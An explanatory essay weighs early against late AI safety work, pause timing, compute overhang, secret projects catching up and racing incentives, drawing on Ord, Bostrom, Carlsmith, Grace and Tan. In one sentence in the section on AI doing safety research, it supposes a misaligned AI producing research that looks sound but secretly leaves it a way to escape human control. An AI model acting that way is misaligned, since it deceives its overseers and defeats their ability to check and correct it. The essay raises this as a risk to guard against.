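The chance of being too late depends heavily on how long safeguards take to prepare, but the value of starting early is about the same either way. This is because LEAP's experts spread the probability of AGI quite evenly over the next four decades, so AGI is about equally likely to arrive in any five-year period within that span.

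A head start is worth more if AGI is likely to arrive in the years just after the work would finish. Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and a 10% chance that it comes by about 2029. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, starting a three-year project in 2027 rather than 2032 cuts the chance of finishing after transformative AI arrives from about 37% to 14%.

Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028, which leaves almost no time to prepare. A one-year project beginning in January 2027 would have that same chance of finishing too late, and a 12-year project would have had to begin in 2016 to finish by the end of 2027. If TED-AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, finishing 12 years of work begun that January would require delaying it by about 11 years, and finishing three years of work would require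 a two-year delay.

None of these figures is the chance of a catastrophe. If AGI without safeguards had a 20% chance of causing one, and the safeguards always worked, a nine-point gain in the chance of having them ready in time would reduce the overall risk by 1.8 points. The actual reduction could differ, because half-finished safeguards might also help and finished ones might fail.

### Early work and late work

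A year of safety work in 2027 may be worth a very different amount from a year in 2038, though the example treats them as equal. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord described people as nearsighted about distant dangers. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safe, then learn that the danger came from another kind, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

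Other work is more valuable when done early. Correcting a field's direction helps more before people have spent years going the wrong way. People who acquire training and political influence sooner can use them for longer. Growth can compound, and Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so it needs to start early. Ord was least sure how much this last point mattered, since business examples suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

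In 2014 Ord relied on Müller and Bostrom's survey, which gave a median date of 2040, so "later" meant decades away. If the AI Futures Project is right, the late period has already begun. Ord's reasoning would then favour direct research now over founding a new field.

With longer timelines, institutions and ideas have time to develop. Ord recalls not knowing what the researcher Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met about ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. More time to think also helps with arms control. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove that they were destroying bombers. Eventually someone suggested sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. An agreement to limit AI may need equally inventive inspection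 methods.

Some direct safety work may also be worth doing long before the expected date. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) points out that only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives early, while many more will be able to prepare for AI that arrives late. If each extra researcher adds less than the one before, a researcher may achieve more by preparing for early arrival, even if it is less likely.

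Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away:

value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = relative likelihood × relative usefulness of today's work × relative neglect

The median estimates from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The first means that early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI, but multiplying all three made work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable. A second model, which counted only work that attracts more work, favoured late AI by about 1.5 to 1. The individual estimates varied enough to reverse either result, and Cotton-Barratt drew only the weak conclusion that early AI deserved more attention.

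LEAP's newer dates would raise the first factor. They imply roughly a 35% chance of AGI within 20 years of 2027 and a 45% chance in the following 50 years, a ratio of nearly 0.8. If the other estimates were unchanged, preparing for early AI would now be the better choice under both models. But those estimates probably have changed, since far more people work on AI safety than in 2015.

Slow projects can still be worthwhile when the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain. Ord sees about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years, so a book or organisation that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, it would keep at most 35% to 65%. That is the chance that TED-AI has not arrived by 2028, and it would fall further over the following four years.

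### When AI does the safety research

The strongest reason to value late time is that researchers could then study the system they are worried about and use AI to do much of the work. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models this as a "safety windfall" that begins when AGI exists but nobody has deployed it widely:

| Period | Pace of safety progress | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | Moderate | Researchers can study only weaker systems |
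| First weeks or months | Very fast | They can test and adjust the real system |
| About the next year | Fast | AI helps, but the easiest problems are gone |
| Several more years | Moderate | Harder problems offset the better tools |
| After that | Very slow | Only fundamental research remains |

In Bostrom's models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years at this stage, and sometimes to reach it faster, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom assumes the phases, so his models show what would follow from a safety windfall but are not evidence that one will happen.

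Carlsmith also values time gained late, when AI can help with the research, because human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow". If AI multiplied research labour by ten and progress rose in proportion, the 12 years of work in the worked example would take about 14 months. If progress rose only with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's model of AI research, the work would take nearly four years. A month of delay at the end would be worth ten months at the start in the first case and about three in the second.

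This calculation assumes that people can trust the AI's work. A system with the wrong goals could produce research that looks sound but leaves it a way to escape human control, and human researchers might need much of the time gained to check it. AI also can't speed up everything, since governments still have to negotiate and ratify treaties. Some people who doubt that AI can solve alignment want a pause long enough to create more intelligent humans who could solve it, and Carlsmith expects methods based on human biology to take more than a decade.

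Extra time late in development is also valuable only if something holds back the technology. If a company gives its AI to safety and capability researchers alike, both will speed up, and the safety researchers may not catch up. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, acknowledges that it may make sense to save restraint for this period, because a developer with a lead of a few months can use it only once and may gain more by using it close to AGI. Bostrom similarly warns that people who see an early pause achieve nothing may refuse a later one. These are better arguments against pausing early than against preparing early, because a well-timed pause requires inspection methods, trained staff and political support to be in place already.

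### Overhang

A slowdown may reduce danger less than it seems to, because chips and algorithms can keep improving while large training runs stop. When developers resumed, they would have an overhang of unused computing power and know-how. AI might then advance in one large jump, after years without intermediate systems for society to get used to.

Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued while governments halted frontier training for two years, each chip would become eight times as useful. If the supply of chips also doubled every year (an invented figure), there would be four times as many chips. Developers would then resume training with up to 32 times as much effective computing power as before.

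A slowdown that also limits computing power builds up less overhang. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, the increase in the example would be eightfold. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow too, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. If that progress slowed by half, the increase would be less than threefold. Governments could also tighten the limit as algorithms improved, then relax it in stages so that nobody used the whole overhang at once.

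This answers much of the objection, provided everyone keeps to the limit until the end. If an agreement suddenly collapsed, whoever moved first could use whatever overhang remained. A head start on safety research creates no overhang, unless researchers also learn from it how to make AI more capable.

### Rivals who keep going

If one developer slows down alone, it gains only as much time as its lead over the next developer. Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months and says it is unclear who holds it. That might cover the first period in his model, when safety work progresses very fast, but not the following year.

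A treaty would cover more developers but might miss secret projects. Carlsmith's estimate of how long a hidden project would take to catch up with a paused frontier amounts to:

time to catch up = 8 months × log₂(1 ÷ the project's share of the leader's computing power)

A secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% would take about four and a half. It might take longer because it would have few chips for experiments, or less time if AI sped up its research. Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing power could probably hold for at least a few years, but that hidden algorithmic progress is a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a pause lasting decades.

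A harder question is whether rivals would agree to stop at all. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared catastrophe does nothing to slow a race that has already begun. In simplified form, suppose the winner gains *P* after costs, the loser gets *S*, and either side's AI would bring both an expected loss of *L* from catastrophe:

- deploying first: *P* − *L*
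- letting the rival deploy first: *S* − *L*

The same *L* appears on both lines, so deploying first is better whenever *P* exceeds *S*, however bad the catastrophe. Tan therefore expects warning shots to fail as well. Making developers liable for the harm they cause would impose a cost on them that their rivals do not share, and sharing the winnings would make coming second less bad.

The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if you don't. If waiting means nobody deploys, a large enough *L* makes waiting better, as in Grace's arms-race game. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their model covers the choice players face before a race, while Tan's covers a race already under way. If both models are right, alarm is more useful before a race becomes entrenched,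 and afterwards it needs an enforceable agreement to have much effect.

Safety work can also help when a rival never slows down, because the rival might use the results. In one of Grace's models, the rival puts all its effort into capability, your safety work is half as useful to the rival as to you, and unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. Your best choice is still to put everything into safety and lose the race, because making the rival safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Other plausible numbers favour racing, so the model mainly shows that a determined rival is not by itself a sufficient reason to race.

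### What a delay costs

A delay also postpones whatever good superintelligence would do. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left and would have about 1,400 if their annual risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On those assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately would increase life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

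Few people would accept that gamble, and Bostrom's main question is how long to wait while safety improves. In the simplest version of the model, the delay that maximises life expectancy is:

best delay = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if launch happens today, and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual risk of death is *m*₀ (1/40) before superintelligence and *m*₁ (1/1,400) afterwards. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. It gives these results:

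| Chance of catastrophe today | Safety work removes 5% of the risk a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate or slow pace. If safety work achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay for little benefit, and if it succeeds quickly, a long delay is unnecessary.

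Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. An average of 40 remaining years gives a death rate of 2.5% a year, but most people die old, and only about 0.75% of those now alive die each year. For a delay of a few years, the lower figure is closer to what people would lose. Using it in the formula lengthens the delay in the table from 3.2 years to about 8.6.

The larger disagreement is about whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive now, while Carlsmith calls leaving out future people in this context "a morally glaring omission". Waiting is still risky for humanity as a whole, because an engineered pandemic or nuclear war could end civilisation before superintelligence arrived to help prevent it. Carlsmith puts that risk at about 0.1% a year. To be worthwhile, another year of delay would then need to reduce the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage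 points, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive now.

This does not justify waiting until the risk is zero. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors would accept a higher one. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom explicitly declines to draw a policy from his models, in which a pause just before deployment is often best.

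Grace suggests putting more effort into narrow medical systems during a slowdown, so some of the benefits need not wait for superintelligence. Superintelligence would also take time to save lives because new treatments need trials and factories, but in the simple model the death rate falls on the day of launch. For both reasons, a delay would lead to fewer deaths than the table implies. It would still lead to some, and it would bring little benefit if nobody used it to make AI safer.
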